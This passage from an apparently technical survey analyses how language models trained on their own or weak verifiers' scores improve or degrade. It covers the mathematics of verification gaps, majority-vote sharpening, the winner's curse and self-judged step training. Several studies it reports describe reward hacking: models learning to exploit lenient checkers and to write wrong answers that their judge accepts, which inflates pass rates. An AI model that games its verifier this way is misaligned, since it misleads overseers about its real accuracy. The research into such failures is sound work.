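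Researchers disagree about how well a fixed test can predict the outcome of training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that a checker's selection error, meaning its error in choosing among outputs, predicted what happened when a model trained on its scores, but its overall accuracy did not. The model learned to exploit checkers that were too generous, while checkers that were too strict only weakened the training signal. The evidence comes from a single 4-billion-parameter model and a narrow family of rule-based tasks. *PRIME* (2026), by contrast, found that checkers with higher scores on its fixed benchmark also produced better models in later training. In that training, however, a solution earned a reward only if its final answer also matched the answer key, which limited the harm a mistaken checker could do.

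## Mathematical results on training from self-scores

Mathematical models of training replace the neural network with a simple rule for how the probabilities of its outputs change. This lets researchers work out how a judge's errors will shape a language model over many rounds, which fixed tests of the judge can't show. The conclusions hold only where real training follows the rule closely enough.

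### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, separate the scoring in a round from the model update that follows it. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of model $f$'s outputs, which in their experiments is the share with the right final answer. Each output $y$ to a problem $x$ gets a weight $w(x,y)$ based on its self-score, for example 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. Reweighting the model's outputs gives a new distribution,

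$$f_w(y\mid x)=\frac{f(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)}{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim f}[w(x,y')]},$$

and the generation–verification gap is the resulting gain in average quality:

$$\text{gap}(f)=J(f_w)-J(f).$$

Training then produces a model $f'$ that imitates $f_w$ imperfectly. Suppose its average quality differs from that of $f_w$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Adding and subtracting $J(f_w)$ gives

$$J(f')-J(f)=\big[J(f_w)-J(f)\big]+\big[J(f')-J(f_w)\big]\ \ge\ \text{gap}(f)-\varepsilon.$$

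A round's gain therefore differs from the gap by at most the error of the update. The gain can be much larger than the gap if training also teaches the model something else, such as the answer format that a benchmark expects, so Song and colleagues prefer to measure the gap itself instead of comparing accuracy before and after training.

For a single problem, the gap has a simple form. If $u$ is the quality of an output, then

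$$\mathbb{E}_{f_w}[u]-\mathbb{E}_f[u]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_f(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}_f[w]}.$$

The gap on a problem is positive exactly when better solutions to that problem tend to get higher weights. If this holds on every problem, the overall gap is also positive. If a judge's scores reflect only how hard each problem is, the gap is zero.

For a judge that accepts or rejects, let $v$ be the share of solutions that are right, $a$ the share of right solutions it accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong solutions it accepts. The formula becomes

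$$\text{gap}=\frac{v(1-v)(a-b)}{va+(1-v)b},$$

which is positive whenever $a>b$ and the model produces both right and wrong solutions. A judge that errs 10% of the time in each direction has a gap of 0.40 on a problem where 10% of solutions are right, but only 0.09 where 90% are. The gap thus depends on the model's solutions as well as on the judge. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides by the room left for improvement. It reverses the order here, at 0.44 and 0.88.

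To measure gaps, they sampled 128 solutions per problem from models without instruction training and had each model score its own solutions once each. On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models, including Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, had zero or negative gaps with nearly every scoring method, even though they solved some of the problems. Medium and large models always had positive gaps when they reasoned before scoring. When the score was the probability of the word "Correct", even some models with 14 and 32 billion parameters had no positive gap. Most models also showed no gap on factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) later found a gap on invented facts, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training.

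*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the same name for a different quantity. Its gap is the share of problems with at least one right answer among $K$ samples, minus the share on which the verifier picks a right one. A large gap therefore means that the verifier is failing, whereas under Song and colleagues' definition it means that the scores are useful.

### Random errors and blind spots

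Over several rounds of training, it matters whether a judge keeps missing the same errors. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are wrong, and the judge misses 30% of the wrong ones but never rejects a right one. Out of 100 solutions, the judge accepts 80 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so about 7% of the accepted set is wrong. Training then makes the model reproduce the accepted set.

The result of the next round depends on why the judge missed those six errors. If it misses errors at random, it will catch 70% of the remaining ones. If it always misses certain kinds of error, the remaining errors are all of those kinds, and it will catch none of them.

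| Rounds completed | Wrong solutions if misses are random | Wrong solutions if misses are a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 7.0% |

If the judge has a blind spot, it accepts everything after the first round, so all weights are equal and the gap is zero. Anyone relying on the judge would conclude that the model no longer makes mistakes.

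Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse the random case for GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares rollouts for the same problem. They assume that a checker accepts each right output with probability $a$ and each wrong one with probability $b$, independently of what the output contains. In the simplest version of their model, the share $p$ of wrong outputs changes at the rate

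$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{a-b}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only $a-b$ can change the sign. If $a>b$, errors eventually disappear and noise only slows the process down. If $a<b$, errors take over. This is the same condition as for a positive gap. The model needs some right solutions to begin with, since training can't amplify what the model never produces.

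In practice, $b$ is unlikely to stay constant. The hypothetical judge from the end of the previous section accepts 90% of valid solutions and every solution with one particular kind of error. At the start, $a-b$ is 0.84. After three rounds, the judge accepts 99% of the remaining wrong solutions but still only 90% of valid ones, so $a-b$ is negative. The share of valid solutions peaks at 95.6% and then falls, dropping below half after 33 rounds, because the judge keeps rejecting some valid solutions but never rejects those with the undetected error.

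Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, model a related procedure. A cheap student model answers questions, a stronger verifier checks the answers, and a teacher model replaces those the verifier rejects. The student then trains on the replacements. Let $d_t$ be the share of all answers that are wrong and detected in round $t$, and $b_t$ the share that are wrong and undetected. Their model is

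$$d_{t+1}=(1-c)\,d_t,\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t-\gamma(d_t-d_{t+1})+\alpha b_t.$$

Here $c$ is the fraction of detected errors that training corrects. The constant $\gamma$ measures how much these corrections also reduce undetected errors, and $\alpha$ measures how much training on accepted answers reinforces undetected errors. If $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are both zero, undetected errors never decrease. In the example with 20% errors, they stay at 6% of all answers.

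In a simulation with a simple ten-way classifier, 33% of answers initially contained errors that the verifier did not detect. Training on corrections lowered the final error to 25%, while training on both corrections and accepted answers lowered it only to 30%. The error measured by the verifier was below 5% in both cases. The drop below 33% means that correcting detected errors also reduced the undetected ones a good deal.

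Rajput and colleagues could not confirm the predicted floor in language models, because fine-tuning on the corrections made their students worse. They did confirm that the verifier's estimate of the error can be badly wrong. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student, the estimate stayed near 3% while the true error ranged from 14% to 32%. The share of errors a verifier misses also depends on which model made them. GPT-4o-mini missed 12% of the wrong GSM8K solutions from a student with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a student with 14 billion. A judge whose miss rate was measured on a weak model may therefore miss far more errors once training has made that model stronger.

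*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory of Rad and colleagues on naturally occurring errors, using programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs through. The theory predicts that the share of these programs should fall to zero. The share drifted down in one of three model families and stayed flat in the other two, even in a run twice as long. The flat results could mean that the tests kept missing the same errors, or that the decline was too slow to detect.

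### Sharpening toward the majority answer

Majority-vote rewards have a blind spot built in, because a wrong answer earns full reward whenever it is the most common one. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what this does to the model. They start from the objective behind DPO, in which $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference copy. Its exact solution is

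$$\pi'(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The reward $r$ is 1 for rollouts with the majority answer and 0 for all others. If the majority answer has total probability $p$ before the update, then afterwards it has

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An update that reaches the exact solution multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The updated model becomes the reference for the next round, so the factors compound.

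Suppose that $\beta=1$ and that the most common answer, which has probability 0.40, is wrong. The right answer has probability 0.30, and other wrong answers share the rest.

| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.93 while accuracy falls from 30% to 3%. If the majority answer had been right, the same updates would have raised accuracy from 40% to 93%. This result depends on updating the penalty's reference model during training. If the reference stayed fixed at the original model, the majority answer's probability would rise only to 0.64.

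With repeated full updates, the model ends up answering each problem with its initial majority answer for that problem. A single rollout is then as accurate as a majority vote over many rollouts was at the start. This can be a large improvement, but accuracy cannot rise further unless training on one problem changes the model's answers to others.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this kind of training "sharpening", meaning that it concentrates probability on outputs the model already favours. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding its most likely response can be computationally very hard. They explain that training can help, without adding information, by making that response easy to produce. They acknowledge that this assumes the most likely response is a useful one.

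The theorem of He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer never changes, but a small sample can produce a different majority. In the example above, the right answer gets more votes than the more probable wrong answer in about 29% of samples of eight rollouts. If it also gets more votes than every other answer, the update favours it. He and colleagues checked the assumption on four problems with 1,024 rollouts each, and the majority answer never changed. With that many rollouts, an answer with probability 0.40 almost always gets more votes than one with probability 0.30. They usually trained with eight rollouts, so the check is weak evidence about ordinary training when two answers have similar probabilities. *PowerFlow* (2026) avoids the assumption by averaging the reward over all possible votes. It proves that full updates on this average converge to the answer that was most probable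 at the start, but the proof does not cover training on individual random votes.

More rollouts make the vote more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies problems with two possible answers. If each rollout is right with probability $\rho$, the chance that a vote of $m$ rollouts differs from the answer the model gives more often is at most $e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$. This bound shrinks quickly as $m$ grows, but when the model's more frequent answer is wrong, adding rollouts does not correct it. If each rollout is right 40% of the time, a vote of nine is wrong 73% of the time and a vote of 65 is wrong about 95% of the time. Without outside information, researchers generally cannot tell which problems have a wrong majority.

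### Convergence with partial updates

Real training usually moves only part of the way to the exact solution. In their main theorem, He and colleagues assume that the majority answer's probability rises at every step and conclude that it converges to 1, but this doesn't follow. The sequence 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on keeps rising but never reaches 0.60. Each step is also smaller than a full update, so the sequence meets every stated assumption.

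The proof in their appendix uses a stronger condition. Let $\lambda_k$ be the fraction of the distance to the exact solution that update $k$ covers, let $A=e^{1/\beta}$, and let $e_k=1-p_k$ be the probability that is not yet on the majority answer. Then

$$e_{k+1}=e_k\left(1-\lambda_k\,\frac{(A-1)p_k}{1+(A-1)p_k}\right).$$

The appendix requires every $\lambda_k$ to be at least some fixed positive number $\lambda_{\min}$. One inequality in the proof runs the wrong way, because it replaces the fraction containing $p_k$ with its largest possible value where the argument needs a lower bound. This is easy to repair. Since $p_k$ never falls, the fraction is always at least its starting value, which gives

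$$e_k\le e_0\left(1-\lambda_{\min}\,\frac{(A-1)p_0}{1+(A-1)p_0}\right)^{k}\to 0.$$

The conclusion therefore holds under the appendix's condition. In the worked case, if every update covers at least a tenth of the distance, the probability outside the majority answer shrinks by at least 4% per update. The exact requirement is only that the sum of the $\lambda_k$ be infinite. The probability of the majority answer still approaches 1 if successive updates cover 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the distance, but not if the fraction halves with each update.

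The speed of convergence also depends on the step size. The main theorem's factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per update, or 0.37 when $\beta=1$, applies only to full updates. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, the factor is eventually about 0.94. In the four-problem check, the majority answer's probability rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% within 50 steps, so vanishing steps were not a problem there.

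### What the self-rewarding guarantees cover

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers a more optimistic result, that repeated self-rewarding is stable and can recover from a poor start. Putting its reward, the current model's log-probability for the whole response, into the exact solution above gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, each full update squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose a problem has three possible responses: a wrong one with probability 0.40, and a right one and another wrong one with 0.30 each. After three updates, the first wrong response has probability 0.83 and the right one has 0.08, which is the same sharpening as before but slightly slower.

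The main theorem concerns the final model after $T$ rounds, each with $n$ pairs of responses. Let $F_T$ be the share of prompts on which that model gives its favourite response, meaning its own most likely one, a probability of at most $1-\delta$. With high probability, and up to constants and logarithmic factors, $F_T$ is no larger than

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}\right).$$

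The theorem therefore guarantees that the model becomes confident but not that it is correct, so it would still hold if the model became certain of the wrong response in the example.

The result assumes that the family of models that training can reach contains the exact solution of each update, and that $\beta$ is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt n$. It also assumes that two constants, $c$ and $\gamma$, are positive in every round, including future rounds, which can't be checked in advance. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its most likely response on any prompt. The constant $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely.

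The remaining constant, $\kappa_0$, measures how unsure the model is at the start. It is the average, over prompts, of the reciprocal of the probability that the initial model gives its most likely response. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves that in some cases no method can reliably make an unsure model confident in a single round unless $n$ is large compared with $\kappa_0$. Over several rounds, the term containing $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially, and the paper gives this as the reason self-rewarding can overcome a poor start.

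This claim is weaker than it looks, because extra rounds can at most halve the bound as stated. The definition of $c$ includes the initial model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, and the term that shrinks is never larger than the term that remains. Most of the protection against a poor initial model comes from assuming a reasonable value of $c$.

Long reasoning traces make such a value unlikely. If the most likely response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. The bound would then be uninformative unless each round had far more than 38,000 pairs.

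A model's confidence can still be a useful training signal. When the model's most likely response has a probability of one half or less, a decoder that always picks the most likely next token can miss it. Sharpening helps the decoder find that response, which improves accuracy on problems where the response is correct.

### The winner's curse

Selection also distorts estimates of how much a model has improved. When a procedure keeps the candidate with the highest of several noisy scores, that candidate tends to be both good and lucky, so its score overstates its quality. This effect is known as the winner's curse.

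Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. In a simplified version, the true quality of candidates varies with standard deviation $s$, and each score adds independent noise with standard deviation $e$. If both follow normal distributions, the best-scoring of $K$ candidates beats the average candidate by

$$\underbrace{\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}_{\text{measured}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}_{\text{true}},$$

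where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. (It is unrelated to $\kappa_0$ above.) The difference between the two is the overstatement.

Suppose that true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise in the scores has one of 6. On average, the highest-scoring of four candidates appears to be 6.9 points above the mean but is really 1.4 points above it. With sixteen candidates, the apparent gain is 11.9 points and the real gain is 2.4. Adding candidates increases the real gain, but it increases the overstatement more. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes the same relationship using $\rho$, the correlation between scores and true quality. Selecting by score gives $\rho$ times the gain of selecting by a perfect score, and in this example $\rho$ is about 0.45.

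In self-training, any step that keeps the top-scoring candidate introduces an upward bias. The average self-score of the chosen traces will overstate their quality, and so will the score of whichever round looks best. Scoring the winner again with fresh noise removes this bias, but not errors due to a blind spot, because the judge will repeat them.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, Qwen models rewrote their own instructions without changing their weights. Each loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of tasks with known answers. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 separate tasks by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 tasks, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The loops reused the same tasks in every round, which the formula doesn't cover, so these figures include the effect of repeated selection as well as that of a single lucky pick. The scores were based on known answers,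 so the inflation didn't come from a judge mistaking wrong answers for right ones.

Most rewrites after the first did harm, and only 4% to 39% improved on the current instruction, so apparent improvements are especially suspect. A change that lowers true accuracy by one standard deviation of the noise still looks like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the loop records an average gain of about half a standard deviation.

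### How the results fit together

These results are consistent, since a single example can satisfy all of them. Suppose half of a set of problems are easy, and the model answers each of them correctly with probability 0.80. On the other half, its most common answer is wrong and has probability 0.20, the right answer has probability 0.15, and many rarer answers share the rest. The model trains on majority-vote rewards with $\beta=1$, full updates and enough rollouts to identify the most common answer reliably.

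| Full updates | Average reward | Accuracy of a single rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 47.5% |
| 1 | 0.66 | 51.4% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 51.7% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 50.9% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 50.4% |
| Limit | 1.00 | 50.0% |

The generation–verification gap is positive for the first two updates and negative from the third onward. Each change in accuracy is exactly equal to the gap, because the updates are full. Accuracy rises at first because the model improves quickly on the easy problems. It then falls because the model has little left to gain on those problems and is still getting worse on the hard ones.

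The condition of Rad and colleagues applies separately to the easy and hard problems. Training eliminates errors on the easy problems, where the vote accepts only right answers, and makes errors dominant on the hard ones, where it accepts only a wrong answer. The model becomes confident on all of them, which is all that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* guarantees. In the limit, all rollouts for a problem agree, so the vote accepts every rollout and can't detect any of the remaining errors.

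The final reward of 1.00 is twice the true accuracy. The example contains no noise, so none of this gap comes from the winner's curse. Choosing the round with the best score from noisy measurements would overstate accuracy further. Accuracy also rises and then falls in real training runs with these rewards, but in those runs all problems share the same weights, so an update on one problem can change the answers to others.

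## Training runs in which the model judges its own steps

When the same model writes the reasoning and judges it during training, every update changes both abilities. Zhang and colleagues developed process-based self-rewarding, in which the model compares candidate reasoning steps and then trains on the step it preferred. The original self-rewarding method graded whole responses, and models trained with it became less accurate in mathematics.

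### Teaching the first judge

The base models, Qwen2.5-Math with 7 and 72 billion parameters, were poor at judging steps. Given three worked examples, the smaller model picked the better of two steps 57.2% of the time and the larger one 73.4%, while random guessing would be right half the time. Before the first round, Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other models to train them to judge steps.

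The researchers first trained a process reward model on the human-labeled steps in PRM800K. A tree search then generated alternative next steps for the same partial solutions, and the process reward model picked the best and worst alternative at each point. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 compared each pair twice, once in each order, and explained its verdicts. The researchers kept a pair only if o1 gave the same verdict both times and agreed with the process reward model. This left 4,679 pairs, of which they set aside 500 as a test set.

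o1 also divided 28,889 existing solutions into numbered steps to give the model practice in writing steps. Fine-tuning on both kinds of data produced M1. After that, no other model supplied judgments, but M1's standards came from human labels and from o1.

### Three rounds of step choice

M1 builds preference pairs by counting wins, as in the opening algebra example, but with six candidates for each step. If all six tie, the procedure deletes the previous step and its preference pair, then tries again from there.

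This rollback rule removes very little noise. Six candidates make 15 pairs, and 15 wins can't be divided equally among them. A complete tie is therefore possible only if the judge can return a draw or compares each pair in both orders. A judge that gave one random verdict per pair would never trigger a rollback, so it would supply a preference pair at every step.

Each round ends with a DPO update on the step pairs. M1 built pairs from 400 problems to train M2, M2 built pairs from 800 to train M3, and M3 built pairs from 1,200 to train M4. Because the amount of data grew each time, a larger gain in a later round would not show that the judge had improved.

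For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran whole-answer self-rewarding on the same base models. The table gives average percent accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | What the judge scores | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Whole answers | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B | Single steps | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 72B | Whole answers | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
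| 72B | Single steps | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |

Two small benchmarks distort the averages that make judging steps look clearly better than judging whole answers. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, but each benchmark counts for a sixth of the average, so a single AIME problem moves it by more than half a point. In the 72B step-judging run, about four fifths of the gain came from solving three more AIME problems and five more AMC problems. The decline in the 72B whole-answer run came entirely from three problems on the same two benchmarks.

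Step judging had a smaller advantage on the other four benchmarks. Between M1 and M4, it gained an average of 2.6 points at 7B and 1.3 at 72B, compared with 0.9 and 0.2 for whole-answer judging. The most reliable single result is the 7B model's rise on MATH from 69.5% to 73.3%, because that test has 5,000 problems.

Self-judging also raised the average score less than the fine-tuning that came before it. Fine-tuning on the initial data raised the 7B model's average from 36.1% to 51.3%, and the three rounds of self-judged training that followed added 4.4 points.

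The comparison can't show that better scores caused the step method's advantage, because the two methods differ in several ways. They started from different judging data, one compares pairs while the other assigns grades, and the step method gets a preference pair from every step instead of one from each problem. A run with randomly labeled steps would show how much the verdicts contributed.

Xiong and colleagues included this kind of control in a related experiment without repeated rounds. They froze a model and trained a small add-on that lets it reject its own bad steps and sample new ones. This raised Qwen3-14B's average on five sets of competition problems from 54.5% to 64.6%. Rejecting steps at random left the average at 54.5%, which shows that the verdicts mattered. But the add-on learned from rollouts checked against known answers, so the result doesn't show that a model can improve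 its judging from its own verdicts.

### Choosing between steps and grading solutions

Zhang and colleagues preferred pairwise comparison because, in a test, agreement with human evaluation was 0.88 for choices between two steps and 0.32 for grades of whole solutions. Step choices were also more consistent, at 0.84 against 0.72. The judge was GPT-4o, so the test compared the two ways of judging but did not measure the accuracy of M1 or its successors.

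The two agreement figures are also on different scales. A random choice between two steps agrees with a person half the time, while a random grade from 0 to 5 matches a person's grade about one time in six. If agreement meant giving the same grade, and guesses were spread evenly, correcting for chance would turn 0.88 into 0.76 and 0.32 into 0.18. Step comparison still does much better. But the test changed both the amount of text being judged and the form of the verdict, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from judging steps or from comparing pairs. The grades came from the original self-rewarding prompt, which doesn't ask about validity.

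### A fixed test for a changing model

The main evidence on the trained judges comes from the 500 test pairs set aside at the start.

| Judge | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 92.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| 72B | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.6% |

Zhang and colleagues see a slight decline followed by a recovery, which they attribute to the models' growing mathematical ability. The changes are too small to support this interpretation. Each pair counts for 0.2 points, so the largest drop is six pairs at 7B and three at 72B. The sampling error of a single 7B figure is about 1.2 points. The test does show that three rounds of training on solutions did not make the models lose the ability to judge pairs like these.

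This test can't show how accurately M2, M3 and M4 judged the steps they wrote themselves, partly because its pairs are unusually easy. Each pair contrasts the best and worst steps from a search, and was kept only if two other models had already agreed on it. During training, the judge compares six samples from one model. Xiong and colleagues found that such samples often differ very little. For example, a judge that is right on 93% of clear-cut pairs and 55% of close ones would be right about 63% of the time in training if four fifths of the pairs there were close.

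A second problem is that the labels record what o1 and the process reward model agreed on, so a judge that has learned an error both models make is marked correct for repeating it. Finally, the pairs stay the same while the model's writing changes, so they can't reflect errors that training makes more common.

If a judge is right about 90% of the time, roughly 400 independently labeled pairs of new steps are enough to estimate its accuracy on such steps to within three percentage points. Human experts could label that many pairs from each round. Labeling them by continuation share would be much less practical, because it needs so many rollouts to tell similar steps apart.

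Another experiment in the same paper gives some indirect evidence about fresh steps. Zhang and colleagues had the 72B models sample six candidates per step while answering benchmark problems and continue from the one they judged best. On MATH, this raised M1's accuracy from 76.0% to 79.1% and M4's from 76.6% to 79.3%. These gains are relative to greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token, rather than to the average candidate, but they still suggest that M4's judgments of its own steps were useful. On the other three larger benchmarks, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.9.

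Training carried over little of the benefit of step selection to the model's answers without it. M1 could already gain about three points on MATH by selecting among its own steps, but three rounds of training on such selections improved its answers without selection by at most one point.

### Fewer and longer steps

As training went on, the models wrote solutions of about the same length but divided them into fewer, longer steps. On MATH, the 72B model's average number of steps fell from 8.4 to 5.5 between M1 and M4, while the average length of a step rose from 61 to 97. For the 7B model, the number fell from 9.4 to 5.2 and the length rose from 62 to 113. Multiplying the averages gives a rough total length, which went from 513 to 535 for the 72B model and from 576 to 589 for the 7B model.

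Zhang and colleagues attribute this to longer, better steps that reach the answer sooner, and add that the judge's preferences may also have contributed. Comparing single steps does favor those that get closer to the solution, which is why 2x = 10 won more comparisons in the algebra example than the equally sound 2x − 6 = 4. If the judge consistently prefers such steps, training will teach the model to merge two lines into one, even when this doesn't make the reasoning better.

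A preference for longer text would have the same effect. The DPO update could add to it, because DPO sums the log-ratio over all the tokens in a step, so small changes to many tokens in a long chosen step can lower the loss. Comparing the lengths of chosen and rejected steps in each round would help separate these explanations. Padding seems unlikely to be the main cause, since total length hardly changed on MATH and accuracy went up.

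By M4, the average step on MATH was about 1.6 times as long as at M1, so each comparison probably covered more inferences. If each inference is valid 97% of the time, a step with three inferences is sound 91% of the time. A step that starts well but ends with an error also gets a single win or loss, which makes step-level training more like whole-answer training. The 500 test pairs kept their original form, so results on them could not show these effects.

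### Small reasoners and their verifiers

*SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed two models through three rounds. The reasoner solves the problems, and the verifier, which starts each round as a copy of the reasoner, learns to score steps. The models were small, with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, and worked on grade-school mathematics and short programs.

In each round, the verifier scores the steps of a solution and marks the point where the scores change most sharply as the likely first error. The reasoner then continues the solution several times from the steps around that point. A step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the known answer. The verifier trains on its own labels after these checks have corrected them. It then ranks whole solutions by their average step score, and the reasoner trains on the resulting preference pairs. Checking only around the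 suspected error takes one-third to one-half as much computation as checking every step.

To test how well the verifiers found errors, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark the first wrong step in 3,786 GSM8K examples. They compared the verifier's accuracy on these examples with the accuracy of the reasoner's own continuations. The difference, which they call the reasoner–verifier gap, widened over the rounds when the verifier learned only from final answers and narrowed when it also learned from checked steps. The verifiers trained only on final answers improved at first, then tended to get worse.

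They also measured how often the verifier's labels for a solution failed the reasoner's check. The table gives these rates for solutions to GSM8K problems.

| Verifier and reasoner | Qwen 0.5B | Llama 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from round 1 | 58.6% | 60.3% | 54.5% |
| Verifier from round 1, reasoner from round 3 | 58.7% | 61.5% | 56.5% |
| Both from round 3 | 54.6% | 54.5% | 51.4% |

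Chen and colleagues conclude that the two models need to be updated together, but the main benefit seems to have come from a better verifier. Retraining the verifier lowered the failure rate by four to seven points, while replacing only the reasoner with a later one raised it by no more than two. Even after retraining, more than half of the verifier's labelings failed the check.

A low failure rate would not prove that the labels were correct, because the reasoner and the verifier could make the same error. The comparison also used the same solutions throughout, so it couldn't detect new kinds of error in later solutions, and neither could the 500 pairs of Zhang and colleagues.

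The step checks helped the reasoner. After three rounds, the Qwen model solved 41.6% of GSM8K problems with them and 39.7% without. GRPO with the answer key did better for that model, at 46.2%, but not for the other two. Every version relied on known answers, so the study supports retraining the verifier when answers are available but does not show whether a judge can stay accurate without them.

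### Measuring judges on new outputs

*RL Tango* (2025) comes closer to providing the missing measurement. It trains a generator and a separate verifier together by reinforcement learning, and the verifier writes a verdict on each step. In one experiment, both models had 1.5 billion parameters, and the task was to join the last letters of a list of words. Each step extracts one letter, so a program can check every step of every new solution.

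When both models trained, the verifier's F1 score on steps rose steadily, although its reward depended only on whether it had judged the final answer correctly. When the generator was frozen, the verifier soon stopped improving. When the verifier was frozen, its score shifted slightly as the generator's solutions changed, and its poor step rewards limited the generator's improvement at first. New solutions can therefore help a judge learn, as long as something outside the judge corrects it. However, joining letters is much simpler than checking a proof, and using a separate verifier avoids any conflict between writing and judging in the same weights.

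Outside correction can also fail when most solutions are correct or most are incorrect. In *RL Tango*, most of the generator's answers were wrong early in training, and the verifier quickly learned to call everything incorrect. Giving more weight to the rarer correct solutions prevented this. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* reports a similar problem with a scorer based on log-probability ratios. When the scorer kept training on new rollouts without balancing right and wrong solutions, its accuracy soon fell toward chance, and the model it was training did worse than with a frozen scorer. With balancing, continued training worked better than freezing the scorer.

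A scorer can also become less useful without changing. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a model trained with DPO on rankings from a learned step scorer. When the scorer had learned from only 10,000 rollouts, its scores kept rising during the model's training while the model's success at the task peaked and then fell. This is an example of score drift, a change during training in how far the scores are from true quality.

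Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. The model wrote four answers to each GSM8K question, judged them without a reference answer, and trained by DPO to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones. Zhou checked new answers against an answer key that was not available during writing or judging. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

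To find out whether the judge or the answers had changed, Zhou had the original, frozen judge assess the later answers. Its false acceptance rate on a sample of 128 questions rose from 65% to 89%, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. The model had learned to write wrong answers that the judge was more likely to accept, which a fixed test would not have detected.

Using DPO to reward answers that matched the answer key produced no such inflation and raised accuracy by about three points. This suggests that the judge's verdicts, not DPO, caused the inflation. With Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

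Zhou's main experiment suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep accuracy low, which left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. When Qwen3-4B could reason at length and started at 84% accuracy, the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only about nine points. The judge also judged whole answers, not individual steps. Zhang and colleagues' models were fairly accurate on the easier benchmarks, so inflation as large as in Zhou's main experiment is unlikely there. There was much more room for it on olympiad problems, where M1 was right only about 40% of the time.

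### Rewarding agreement between steps

A model can also score its steps by measuring how closely they match steps in its other solutions, without judging them. *IREASONER* (Sunil, Venmathimaran and Kavitha, 2026) applies this to questions about images. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads both images and text, and trains on 2,500 unlabeled images. One copy of the model writes a question about an image, and another produces five rollouts with numbered steps. The rollouts that end in the most common answer form a group $\mathcal{G}$.

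The method turns each step into a vector and averages the vectors for step $j$ across the group to get a typical step, $\mu_j$. If $e_{i,j}$ is the vector for step $j$ of rollout $i$, the step reward for that rollout is

$$r_i^{\text{step}}=\left(\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{5}\right)^{\gamma}\sum_j w_j\cos(e_{i,j},\mu_j).$$

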